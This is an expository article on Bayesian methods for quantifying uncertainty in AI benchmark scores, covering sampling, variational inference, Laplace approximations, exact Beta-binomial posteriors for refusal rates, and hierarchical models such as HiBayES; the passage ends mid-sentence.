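# Approximate Bayesian inference for uncertainty in AI evaluation results

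## Evaluation scores as estimates, and three ways to compute their uncertainty

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, grade each attempt and report a summary, usually the percentage of passes. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, or harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with its grading rules. The percentage is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, such as the model's success rate on all tasks of that kind. How far to trust the estimate depends on how much data it is based on and how the data were produced.

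Bayesian statistics expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. A formula gives the distribution for the simplest evaluations, but a computer has to approximate it for more complex ones. Sampling methods draw thousands of values, which is accurate but can be slow. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation use optimisation instead, which is often much faster but may get the uncertainty wrong.

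### Where the uncertainty comes from

The raw result of any benchmark is a table with one row per AI system and one column per task, or *item*. Each cell holds a pass, a fail or a partial score. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this table the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. Their matrix for SWE-bench, where AI agents fix problems in real software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns, and their matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. A system's headline score is the average of its row.

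Part of the noise in that average comes from the model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The rest comes from the items, since another set of questions of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, write down both parts for a benchmark of n items with k answers to each. If μ is the average success probability across items, and σ is the standard deviation of that probability from item to item, the variance of the score is

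(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Collecting more answers per item shrinks only the term that contains k. Zhang and colleagues took 50 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to each of the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The score was 85.6%, with a standard error of 0.68 points. From these figures, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for one answer per problem and 0.67 for infinitely many.

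The choice of questions matters even more on small benchmarks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) has 37 questions. Scores from repeat runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.08 on the benchmark's own scale, while the choice of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15. Together they give 0.17 (the square root of the summed squares), so over three quarters of the variance comes from having only 37 questions.

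All of this treats the items as independent draws, and often they aren't. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of a maths problem from one template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, because their formula depends on the number of problems, not the number of templates. In the second case their *coverage*, which is how often the intervals that a method builds contain the true value over many data sets, was 0.51 instead of the intended 0.95.

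Survey statisticians have long corrected for this with the design effect. If m items share each source, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The estimate of ρ from Qiu's pilot data is 0.74. With ten variants per template, this makes the standard error 2.77 times as large as the naive one, raising it from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the spread that Qiu measured.

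Near-copies of one problem are an extreme case, and other groupings can matter little. On SWE-bench, the median share of variance between software repositories was only 0.034. When *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) treated the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU as groups, one standard error rose from 0.00402 to 0.00414, about 3%.

A less obvious choice is what the score should estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions that these represent. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed,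 so the term σ²/n drops out and only the randomness of the answers remains. In the GSM8K example, this lowers the standard error from 0.68 points to about 0.1 with the same data. According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

"The wider population" can mean more than one thing, and computation alone cannot determine which meaning an evaluator should choose. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) matches ways of resampling a benchmark to different assumptions: drawing tasks freely if they are independent, drawing within each repository if a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix, and shifting whole repositories together if their tasks share features that help or hurt every model at once.

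### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a model passes 8 of 10 tasks, and call its unknown success rate θ. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that states which values of θ are plausible before the data come in. A common neutral choice gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same weight. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results for a given θ, here proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)². At θ = 0.8 it is nearly seven times as large as at θ = 0.5. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after taking the data y into account:

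p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

In this example the posterior has a mean of 0.75 and a 95% *credible interval* from 0.48 to 0.94. Given the prior and the model of the data, the success rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. With only ten tasks, the success rate could plausibly be near 50% or above 90%. Whether such intervals also have 95% coverage depends on how well the assumptions fit. A credible interval that treats problems as independent would be unreliable for Qiu's templates, just as a classical one is.

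The denominator p(y), called the *evidence*, makes the posterior add up to one. It is the average of the likelihood over all possible values of the unknowns, weighted by the prior. With a single unknown, this integral is easy to compute.

### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

Real evaluations usually have more structure. For example, a safety benchmark might cover eight domains of harm. An evaluator could pool all the items, which hides differences between domains, or estimate each domain separately, which gives noisy estimates for domains with few items. A *hierarchical model* avoids both extremes by treating the domains' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimating them together with that distribution's unknown mean and spread. *Variational Inference for Fully Bayesian Hierarchical Linear Models* (Parra-Aldana and Sosa, 2025) describes this same advantage, along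 with the model's ability to capture variation both within and between groups.

The effect on a single domain is *partial pooling*. In the simplest version, with normal distributions throughout, a domain with its own average ȳ and standard error s gets the estimate

w ȳ + (1 − w) μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where μ is the mean across domains and τ the standard deviation between them. Say μ is 65%, τ is 6 points and one domain scores 80%. If that score rests on 10 items, s is about 12.6 points, w is 0.18, and the estimate falls to 68%. If it rests on 1,000 items, w is 0.96 and the estimate stays at 79%. A full Bayesian fit also carries along the uncertainty about μ and τ themselves, and it normally works with *log-odds*, log(θ/(1 − θ)), because these can take any value and a normal distribution then makes sense. Truong and Koyejo point out a practical benefit for AI data: a model that answers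 every item correctly has an infinite ability by ordinary maximum likelihood, and a prior pulls the estimate back to something finite.

The evidence is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the unknowns. Eight domains plus μ and τ make ten unknowns, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁰ points. A model with one ability per AI system and one difficulty per item has 634 unknowns for the SWE-bench table above and 12,305 for MMLU-Pro. The integral has no closed form in such models, so computing the posterior requires another method.

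### Sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), or *sampling*, avoids computing the integral. In its basic form, the algorithm starts from a setting of the unknowns, proposes a move, and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new setting's posterior probability to the old one's. Computing this ratio requires only the likelihood and the prior, because p(y) cancels. After many moves, the values it visits follow the posterior, and a 95% credible interval for any quantity is the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its sampled values.

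How well this works depends on how the moves are chosen. Small random steps can take unacceptably long to cover the posterior when there are many unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead treats the current setting as the position of a particle, gives it a random push and uses the gradient of the log posterior to steer it, so that it can land far away at a setting that is still probable. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) cites computation per independent draw that grows roughly as D^(5/4) for D unknowns, against D² for random steps. Going from 10 unknowns to 10,000 then multiplies the computation by about 5,600 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with a million for random steps.

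The user still has to choose how long the particle travels. If the path is too short, the chain wanders again, and if it's too long, the particle loops back and wastes computation. Hoffman and Gelman's No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) sets the path length automatically. It extends the path forwards and backwards in simulated time, by one step, then two, then four, and stops when the path starts to double back on itself. It then picks the next draw from the points along the path, using a rule that keeps the posterior as the chain's long-run distribution. It also tunes the step size automatically. *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025) credits the statistical software Stan, whose sampling engine is a version of NUTS, with making Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the default for general-purpose Bayesian work.

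The guarantee that the chain reaches the posterior holds only in the limit of infinitely many draws. After a finite number the draws can be badly wrong, so users run several chains from different starting points and check that they agree. The standard check is *R-hat*. Let W be the average variance within a chain of N draws, and V the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √( ((N − 1)/N · W + V) / W )

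If every chain has explored the same distribution, V is tiny and R-hat is close to 1, but R-hat rises if one chain is stuck elsewhere. Software first splits each chain in half so that a slow drift within a chain also raises R-hat. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) showed that the older form of R-hat could still miss a chain with only a third of the variance of the others. The paper proposed a version that uses the ranks of the draws, and it recommends running at least four chains and requiring an R-hat below 1.01 instead of the earlier threshold of 1.1.

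Agreement between chains isn't enough if the draws are few or highly correlated. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the correlated ones, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend more than 400. At 400, the error that sampling adds to a posterior mean is one twentieth of the posterior's standard deviation, which hardly matters. They also advise checking the tails separately, because the ends of a credible interval lie there and a chain may explore them less well than the middle. Hierarchical models need particular care because their posteriors can be funnel-shaped, wide where the groups differ a lot and very narrow where they hardly differ. A step size that suits the wide part is too large for the narrow part.

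### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. One picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member, q, that lies closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness, which Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, adopt in their review of the field, is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ | y) ]

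From here on, θ stands for all the unknowns together, p inside KL( ) for the posterior, and E_q for an average over draws from q. The KL divergence is zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise.

As it stands the formula is useless, since it contains the posterior and therefore the evidence p(y). The way out is to replace p(θ | y) with p(y, θ)/p(y), where p(y, θ) is simply the likelihood times the prior. Taking logarithms leaves log p(y) as a separate term, and because it doesn't depend on θ it comes out of the average. Rearranging gives

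log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[ log p(y, θ) ] − E_q[ log q(θ) ]

The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, and we can compute the ELBO without knowing the evidence. It is called the *evidence lower bound* because the divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(y). Since log p(y) remains unknown, we can use the ELBO to compare one q with another, but not to measure how far the best q is from the posterior, which may be far even when the optimiser has converged.

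How poor the approximation is depends on the family. The *mean-field* family treats the unknowns as independent, so its normal version gives each one only a mean and a standard deviation. The *full-rank* normal family adds a correlation for every pair. With D unknowns, mean-field has 2D parameters and full-rank has D + D(D + 1)/2 (Giordano, Ingram and Broderick, 2024, *Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective*). That is 20 against 65 for ten unknowns, and 24,610 against about 76 million for the 12,305 unknowns of the MMLU-Pro table. *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference* (2016), which introduced the widely used automatic version of the method (ADVI), recommends full-rank to anyone interested in posterior variances but warns that it can be prohibitively slow for large data, so the recommendation may be hard to follow for big benchmarks.

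The ELBO is an average that usually has no formula, so ADVI estimates it from random draws. It writes each draw as mean + standard deviation × z, with z from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is then in z, so software can compute the gradient with respect to the mean and the standard deviation. Each optimisation step uses new draws, typically just one. The resulting *stochastic gradients* take little compute but are noisy. Giordano and colleagues describe how users have to tune the step sizes and can find it hard to tell when the optimisation has finished. The ELBO can also have many local peaks. Blei and colleagues fitted a clustering model from ten random starting points, using a version of variational inference without random gradients, and each run ended at a different ELBO value.

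The direction of the divergence can favor an overconfident q, because KL(q ‖ p) averages the log ratio of q to the posterior over q. The log ratio is large where q has mass and the posterior has little, but regions where q has no mass contribute nothing, even if the posterior has mass there. Suppose a posterior has 49.5% of its mass in each of two regions and 1% in a third. A q that puts all its mass in one of the large regions has a KL(q ‖ p) of 0.70, although it misses half of the posterior. A q that spreads its mass evenly over all three regions has a higher KL(q ‖ p), 0.91, because a third of its mass is where the posterior has almost none.

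The same thing happens with correlated unknowns. The posterior of two of them can look like a long, thin diagonal ellipse. A mean-field normal can't tilt, so matching the ellipse's full width would put probability in corners where the posterior has almost none. Minimising KL(q ‖ p) shrinks q to avoid this. Blei and colleagues show that q then gets the mean right but makes the variances too small, by an amount that depends on the correlation. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) over normal distributions would instead recover the posterior's mean and covariance exactly, as *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) recalls, but it requires averaging over the posterior, which is what q is meant to approximate.

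Variational approximations tend to be too narrow, but there are exceptions. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves that in Bayesian linear regression, with a prior of equal width in every direction, mean-field inference overstates the uncertainty of predictions for new inputs that resemble the training data. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) warns that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad if the approximating family can't represent the posterior's shape at all, for instance because the posterior has several peaks.

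### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is simpler still. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that peaks at the same point and whose log density has the same curvature there. With many unknowns, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the covariance is the inverse of its negative.

In the 8-out-of-10 example, the posterior for the success rate peaks at 0.8, and the curvature there implies a standard deviation of 0.126. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, which includes impossible success rates above 1. Doing the calculation in log-odds and converting the interval back gives 0.45 to 0.92, much closer to the exact 0.48 to 0.94. Both calculations use the same data and prior, but the second is more accurate because the posterior is closer to a normal distribution on the log-odds scale.

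The Laplace approximation is exact if the log posterior is quadratic. It should also do well when a single peak dominates and there are enough data to make that peak sharp, according to *Fast and scalable inference in hidden Markov models with Gaussian fields* (2026). *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022) gives the theoretical justification, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior approaches a normal distribution under certain conditions as data accumulate. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) adds that the model must not have too many parameters for its data. This condition matters for item-level models of benchmarks, where every new item adds an unknown difficulty along with its data. The same survey notes that the method uses only the curvature at one point, so minimising the KL divergence typically gives a more accurate covariance,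 and that inverting a large Hessian can take a lot of computation.

### What the saved time costs

Variational inference was orders of magnitude faster than Stan's sampler when Blei and colleagues sorted images into 30 clusters by colour, learning from ten thousand of them. They recommend sampling when the data set is small, expensive and important, and variational inference when the data set is very large or when one wants to try many models quickly. AI evaluation fits both descriptions. Its data sets are small compared with a billion text documents, and a decision to release an AI system may depend on them. But evaluators refit the same statistical model for every new AI system, or dozens of times in cross-validation, and the largest item-level models have tens of thousands of unknowns.

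It's also hard to know what one has given up. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo using an adjoint-differentiated Laplace approximation* (2020) observes that ADVI can be much faster than full sampling, but that judging its accuracy is difficult without an expensive benchmark to compare it with. In practice that tends to mean the very sampling run that the user hoped to avoid. (Cheaper warning signs exist, such as the Pareto k diagnostic, which signals when an approximation is too far off to repair by reweighting its draws.)

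Evaluators already use these methods. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human peer reviews of scientific papers, and checks its main analysis with a hierarchical model fitted by variational inference. For one contrast, between the top-rated human reviewers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on factual correctness, the p-value fell from .046 in the main analysis to below .001 in the hierarchical one. The paper attributes this to the greater statistical power of modelling individual items. That may well be right, but variational inference generally understates variance, which would also lower the p-value. Separating the two explanations would require fitting the same model by sampling.

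A faster approximation can lose accuracy, and whether the loss matters for decisions about AI systems depends partly on how far apart the scores are. Suppose two models differ by 2 points and the correct standard error of the difference is 1.2. The 95% interval then extends 2.4 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. An approximation that understates the standard error by a fifth shortens this to 1.9 points, which excludes zero and makes one model appear to be better. If the models differed by 6 points, the same error would not change the conclusion.

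## Refusal and failure rates: posteriors that need no approximation

Safety evaluations often measure how often a model does one thing, such as refusing a harmful request or revealing confidential information. If each prompt has its own unknown rate, and the rates are independent, the posterior has an exact formula. Evaluators then need neither MCMC nor an approximation, and they can use the formula to check how accurate an approximation is.

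### A Beta distribution for each prompt

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, model the randomness of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. For prompt m, θ_m is the probability that a newly generated answer shows the behaviour of interest, say a refusal. The evaluator generates n_m answers and finds r_m refusals among them. The prior is a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), and the likelihood is proportional to θ^r(1 − θ)^(n−r). Multiplying the two only adds up the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution:

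θ_m | data ~ Beta(α + r_m, β + n_m − r_m)

Setting α = β = 1 gives the uniform prior. With this prior, the posterior for the pass rate of the model that passed 8 of 10 tasks in the earlier example is Beta(9, 3), and any statistics package can compute its mean and percentiles.

Evaluators usually want one number for the whole benchmark. A useful one for safety is the number of prompts whose refusal rate exceeds a threshold such as 95%. The posterior for prompt m gives the probability q_m that its refusal rate exceeds the threshold, so the count is distributed as a sum of independent coin tosses with these probabilities. Its mean is the sum of the q_m, its variance is the sum of q_m(1 − q_m), and its full distribution, the Poisson binomial, can also be computed exactly. For the average refusal rate across prompts, Longjohn and colleagues draw 10,000 values from each Beta distribution and average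 across prompts. These draws are independent, so the simulation avoids the risk in MCMC that a chain gets stuck.

Their refusal study tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. The model refused 98 of them when it always chose the most likely next word. The team also randomly sampled 50 answers per prompt and used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours refusal rates near 0 or 1. The most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. This suggests that the model sometimes complied with about four of the prompts it had refused in the single deterministic run.

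Ten answers per prompt are too few for a threshold as high as 95%. With this prior, ten refusals out of ten give a probability of only 0.69 that the refusal rate exceeds 95%, while fifty out of fifty give 0.98. If a model refused all ten times on each of 100 prompts, the expected number of prompts above the threshold would be only 69.

The second study compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer on 41 prompts in the deterministic run. When answers were sampled randomly, the 95% credible interval for GPT-4o mini's average probability of winning was 51% to 53%. The most probable number of prompts on which it would win at least 75% of the time was 23, a count that can't be estimated from a single run per prompt.

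The narrow interval applies only to these 80 prompts. If they are a sample from a wider population, the win rate of 41 out of 80 has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 40% to 62%. In NIST's terms, the formula measures uncertainty in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Choosing which prompt to run next

Collecting the same number of answers for every prompt can waste money. Suppose a model has refused a prompt five times out of ten. Its refusal rate is almost certainly below 95%, and an eleventh answer would hardly change that conclusion. If it has refused ten times out of ten, whether the rate is above 95% is still uncertain, and a single compliant answer would lower the probability that it is from 0.69 to 0.22.

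Longjohn and colleagues use this to choose which prompt to run next. For every prompt, they compute how much one more answer should reduce q_m(1 − q_m) on average. They run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its Beta distribution and repeat. Each update adds 1 to one of the distribution's two parameters, so recalculating after every answer takes little computation.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, the team compared this rule with cycling through the prompts in order. To match cycling's full-budget accuracy, the rule needed 48% fewer answers on MT-Bench, 47% fewer on 15 household tasks from the text-based simulation ALFWorld, and 40% fewer on 27 web research questions from GAIA. On JailbreakBench, it did not reduce the number of answers needed at the 95% threshold, because the model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time and there was no reason to prioritize any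 of them. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

"Accuracy" here means closeness to the posterior the evaluator would hold after seeing all the stored answers. By that measure, cycling's error on GAIA was 3.4 times the adaptive rule's at ten answers per prompt. When error was measured against a plain count of the prompts whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, the ratio was only 1.11. The paper rightly points out that this count is itself noisy with 20 answers per prompt, but the practical benefit on agent benchmarks is still less certain than the headline savings suggest.

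### Graded answers and stable rankings

Many answers deserve something between a pass and a fail. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to any number of categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused. As with the Beta, the update adds the number of answers in each category to that category's parameter. The evaluator gives each category a weight, and the mean and variance of the weighted benchmark score have exact formulas.

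With two categories, a uniform prior, N trials per question and an observed average of a, the posterior mean is

(1 + N a)/(N + 2)

The posterior mean always rises with a, so it ranks models in the same order as the plain average. The paper's results on stable rankings therefore show the advantage of averages over *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The Bayesian version adds the credible interval.

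Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models on four sets of competition maths problems, with 80 trials per problem. They then resampled the trials and recorded how many it took before the ranking matched the 80-trial ranking and stopped changing. Ranking by averages took 44 trials on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO 2025, while the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. On AIME 2025 the ranking by averages didn't settle within 80 trials, and with 20 models it didn't settle on any of the four sets. The comparison somewhat favours averages, because the reference ranking is also based on averages and pass@k measures something else.

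Most of the instability in model rankings comes from close scores. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 trials per question, the models came out in the right order 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials per question. Credible intervals at least show when the order is still unclear.

The Dirichlet model ignores the order of the grades, so it treats a 4 out of 5 as no closer to a 5 than a 1 is. The revised paper by Longjohn and colleagues outlines a model that uses the order. Its posterior has no exact formula, but if the cut-offs between grades are fixed, each prompt has only one unknown, and a fine enough grid of values gives the posterior to any desired accuracy. If the model must also learn the cut-offs from all prompts together, Longjohn and colleagues use MCMC.

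### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials of a safety test without a single failure. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate θ is Beta(1, 301), and the probability that the rate exceeds some value t is (1 − t)^301. Setting this to 5% gives t = 1 − 0.05^(1/301), or 0.99%, so the failure rate is below 0.99% with 95% probability. The usual normal approximation is useless here because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which gives zero when there are no failures.

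A Laplace approximation in log-odds is more accurate than that, but still poor. On this scale the posterior density is proportional to θ(1 − θ)^301, which peaks at θ = 1/302, and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of 1.00. The 95% bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the peak, which converts back to a rate of 1.70%.

Variational inference with a normal distribution on the same scale finds a lower centre, at a rate of about 0.20%, and nearly the same standard deviation. Its 95% bound is 1.04%, close to the exact one. Further into the tail, both approximations do much worse:

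| Method | 95% upper bound | 99.9% upper bound | Failure-free trials needed for a 95% bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99% | 2.27% | 298 |
| Normal variational fit | 1.04% | 4.30% | 313 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.70% | 6.84% | 513 |

Both approximations are conservative because the exact posterior is skewed in log-odds. It has a long tail towards a failure rate of zero, since 300 trials without a failure are almost as likely at a rate of one in ten thousand as at one in a million. It falls off steeply at the upper end, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced a failure. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it puts too much probability at the upper end.

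Here variational inference understates uncertainty in the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1.00 against the exact 1.28. But it overstates uncertainty in the failure rate itself, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points against 0.33 and an upper bound that is also too high. The common warning that variational inference understates uncertainty therefore depends on the scale used. The error comes entirely from the shape of the posterior, because a model with a single unknown has none of the correlations between unknowns that make mean-field variances too small.

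Because the Laplace approximation is more conservative than the exact formula, an evaluator who requires a 95% bound below 1% would need 215 more clean trials with it.

The choice of prior can matter more than the method of computation. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(0.5, 0.5) lowers the exact 95% bound from 0.99% to about 0.64%, a much larger change than the variational error.

The effect is far larger if every prompt has its own rate. Suppose the 300 trials were 300 different prompts with one answer each, and each prompt has an independent uniform prior. After one answer without a failure, a prompt's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean failure rate of one third. The average over all 300 prompts is also one third, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 36%, although the model never failed. The pooled analysis gives a mean of 0.33% for the same data.

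Both calculations are exact. They differ because 300 independent uniform priors, each of which seems uninformative alone, together imply near certainty that the average rate is about 50%. One answer per prompt is too little data to overcome that. The sensitivity tests by Longjohn and colleagues show the same problem on JailbreakBench, which has only 100 prompts. After five answers per prompt, the average error in the estimated number of prompts above the 95% threshold was about 60 higher with the worst of five symmetric priors than with the best.

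Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the problem, and better priors can too. Hariri and colleagues suggest using trials of an earlier version of a model as prior data for the new one. In their simulations, this improved rankings when the new version had few trials, but a prior equivalent to 16 earlier trials made rankings worse once more data came in. A hierarchical model instead estimates the prior from all prompts together, but evaluators then usually need to approximate the posterior by sampling.

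### Prompts that resemble one another

Independence between prompts is often the least realistic assumption in a safety benchmark, because its designers may find one weakness and then write many variations on it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups such prompts automatically. A small language model converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then merges the closest prompts into clusters. All prompts in a cluster share one attack success rate, which has a uniform prior, and the overall rate is the unweighted average across clusters.

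The number of clusters, S, is unknown too, and its prior centres on about half the number of prompts. This extra unknown means that the posterior has no simple formula, but most of the calculation remains exact. The method is *importance sampling*, which draws values from an easy distribution and reweights them:

1. Draw a value of S from its prior and let the clustering algorithm form that many groups.
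2. Draw each group's success rate from its Beta posterior, and average the rates.
3. Weight the result by the probability of the observed data given that grouping, which has an exact formula.

The weighted averages from 10,000 such draws approximate the posterior for the overall rate. The draws are independent, so they need no check for Markov chain convergence, but a few heavily weighted draws can still dominate the result.

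Llewellyn and colleagues tested two older open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, on four types of attack from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each type had 36 to 64 prompts, and the models answered every prompt 25 times. In cross-validation, clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. They estimate that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

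Clustering changed the estimates most for a group of prompts that try to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. With the plain average, the attack's estimated success rate was 31% for Mamba (95% interval 22% to 40%) and 21% for Pythia (13% to 28%). With clustering, the estimates were 26% (24% to 28%) and 24% (24% to 24%), so the gap between the models shrank from ten points to two. Other estimates changed less; for attacks hidden in a translation task, Mamba's went from 41% (36% to 46%) to 43% (39% to 46%).

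Llewellyn and colleagues' correction for dependence makes intervals narrower, whereas Qiu's correction for shared templates made them almost three times as wide. The results differ because Qiu treats the templates as a sample from a larger population, while Llewellyn and colleagues average over only the clusters in the benchmark. Their interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty about new kinds of attack. Their estimates also change because a large cluster of near-copies now counts only once.

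Some published intervals also look too narrow even for a fixed benchmark. For the version that pools all prompts into one cluster, the paper gives Mamba an interval from 0.31 to 0.31 on the terminal-code prompts. With 58 prompts and 25 answers each, the Beta formula gives a 95% interval from about 29% to 33% for a success rate of 31%. The shifts in the estimates and the better predictions are more convincing evidence for clustering than the interval widths.

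Dependence between prompts can also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. If it reduces the effective number of independent trials from 300 by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.99% to between 1.3% and 5.3%. At the upper end of that range, the increase is far larger than the error of either approximation in the table.

### The limit on what repeated runs can buy

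Running the same prompts again is often cheaper than writing new ones, but it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with 16 models and five runs per problem for each of two prompt templates. Let σ² be the variance of the success probability between problems, as in the formula from Zhang and colleagues, and v the average variance between runs of the same problem.

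Going from one run to infinitely many would remove v, so repetition can reduce the variance of the score by a factor of at most 1 + v/σ². Across the 14 models with consistent settings, this limit had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

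The limit is so low because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Treating all the runs as independent gives an interval that is wrong both for performance on new problems and for performance on these 99 problems. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval from 495 runs was 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for these 99. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that comparing models question by question can greatly reduce the noise from the choice of questions. All the models here attempted the same problems, but even after accounting for that, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable using suitable intervals for performance on new problems.

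The 23% figure won't carry over to every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps randomness low. Repetition would remove more noise at a higher temperature, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. In the GSM8K example from Zhang and colleagues, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 31%.

The best number of runs also depends on costs. If a new problem costs c_p and one more answer costs c_g, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

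R = √( v c_p / (σ² c_g) )

runs per problem. On the LeetCode data, repetition starts to pay once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers, and five runs are optimal at a ratio of roughly 73 to 88. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which is enough for a rough estimate of σ² and v, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

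## HiBayES: hierarchical evaluation data analysed by sampling

Evaluators usually fit hierarchical models by sampling, because the exact Beta formulas no longer apply. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software package for doing this. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The paper's three use cases provide a baseline for judging faster approximations.

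### Nested effects and the sampler

Suppose two models each take four benchmarks, two on coding and two on reasoning. The data are eight counts of correct answers. For model i, domain j and subdomain k (a single benchmark), HiBayES assumes

correct_ijk ~ Binomial(n_ijk, p_ijk)

and builds the log-odds of p_ijk in steps:

- model effect: m_i = μ + σ_m z_i
- domain effect: d_ij = m_i + σ_d z_ij
- subdomain effect, equal to the log-odds of p_ijk: s_ijk = d_ij + σ_s z_ijk

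μ and every z have standard normal priors. Each σ has a half-normal prior (a normal distribution restricted to positive values) with scale 0.1. The σs control the partial pooling, as τ did in the formula for a single domain.

Writing a deviation as σ times z is the *non-centred form*. The centred form would instead draw s_ijk directly from a normal distribution with mean d_ij and standard deviation σ_s. The two forms describe the same distribution, but the centred one produces the funnel that gives samplers trouble, because a σ_s near zero forces every s_ijk to lie very close to d_ij. The prior width of z is one whatever the value of σ_s, so a single step size works better. The non-centred form helps most when each group has little data. With plenty of data the likelihood pins down s_ijk itself, which ties z and σ_s together, and the centred form can then be easier to sample. (The choice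 of form also matters for mean-field fits, since these ignore any such ties.)

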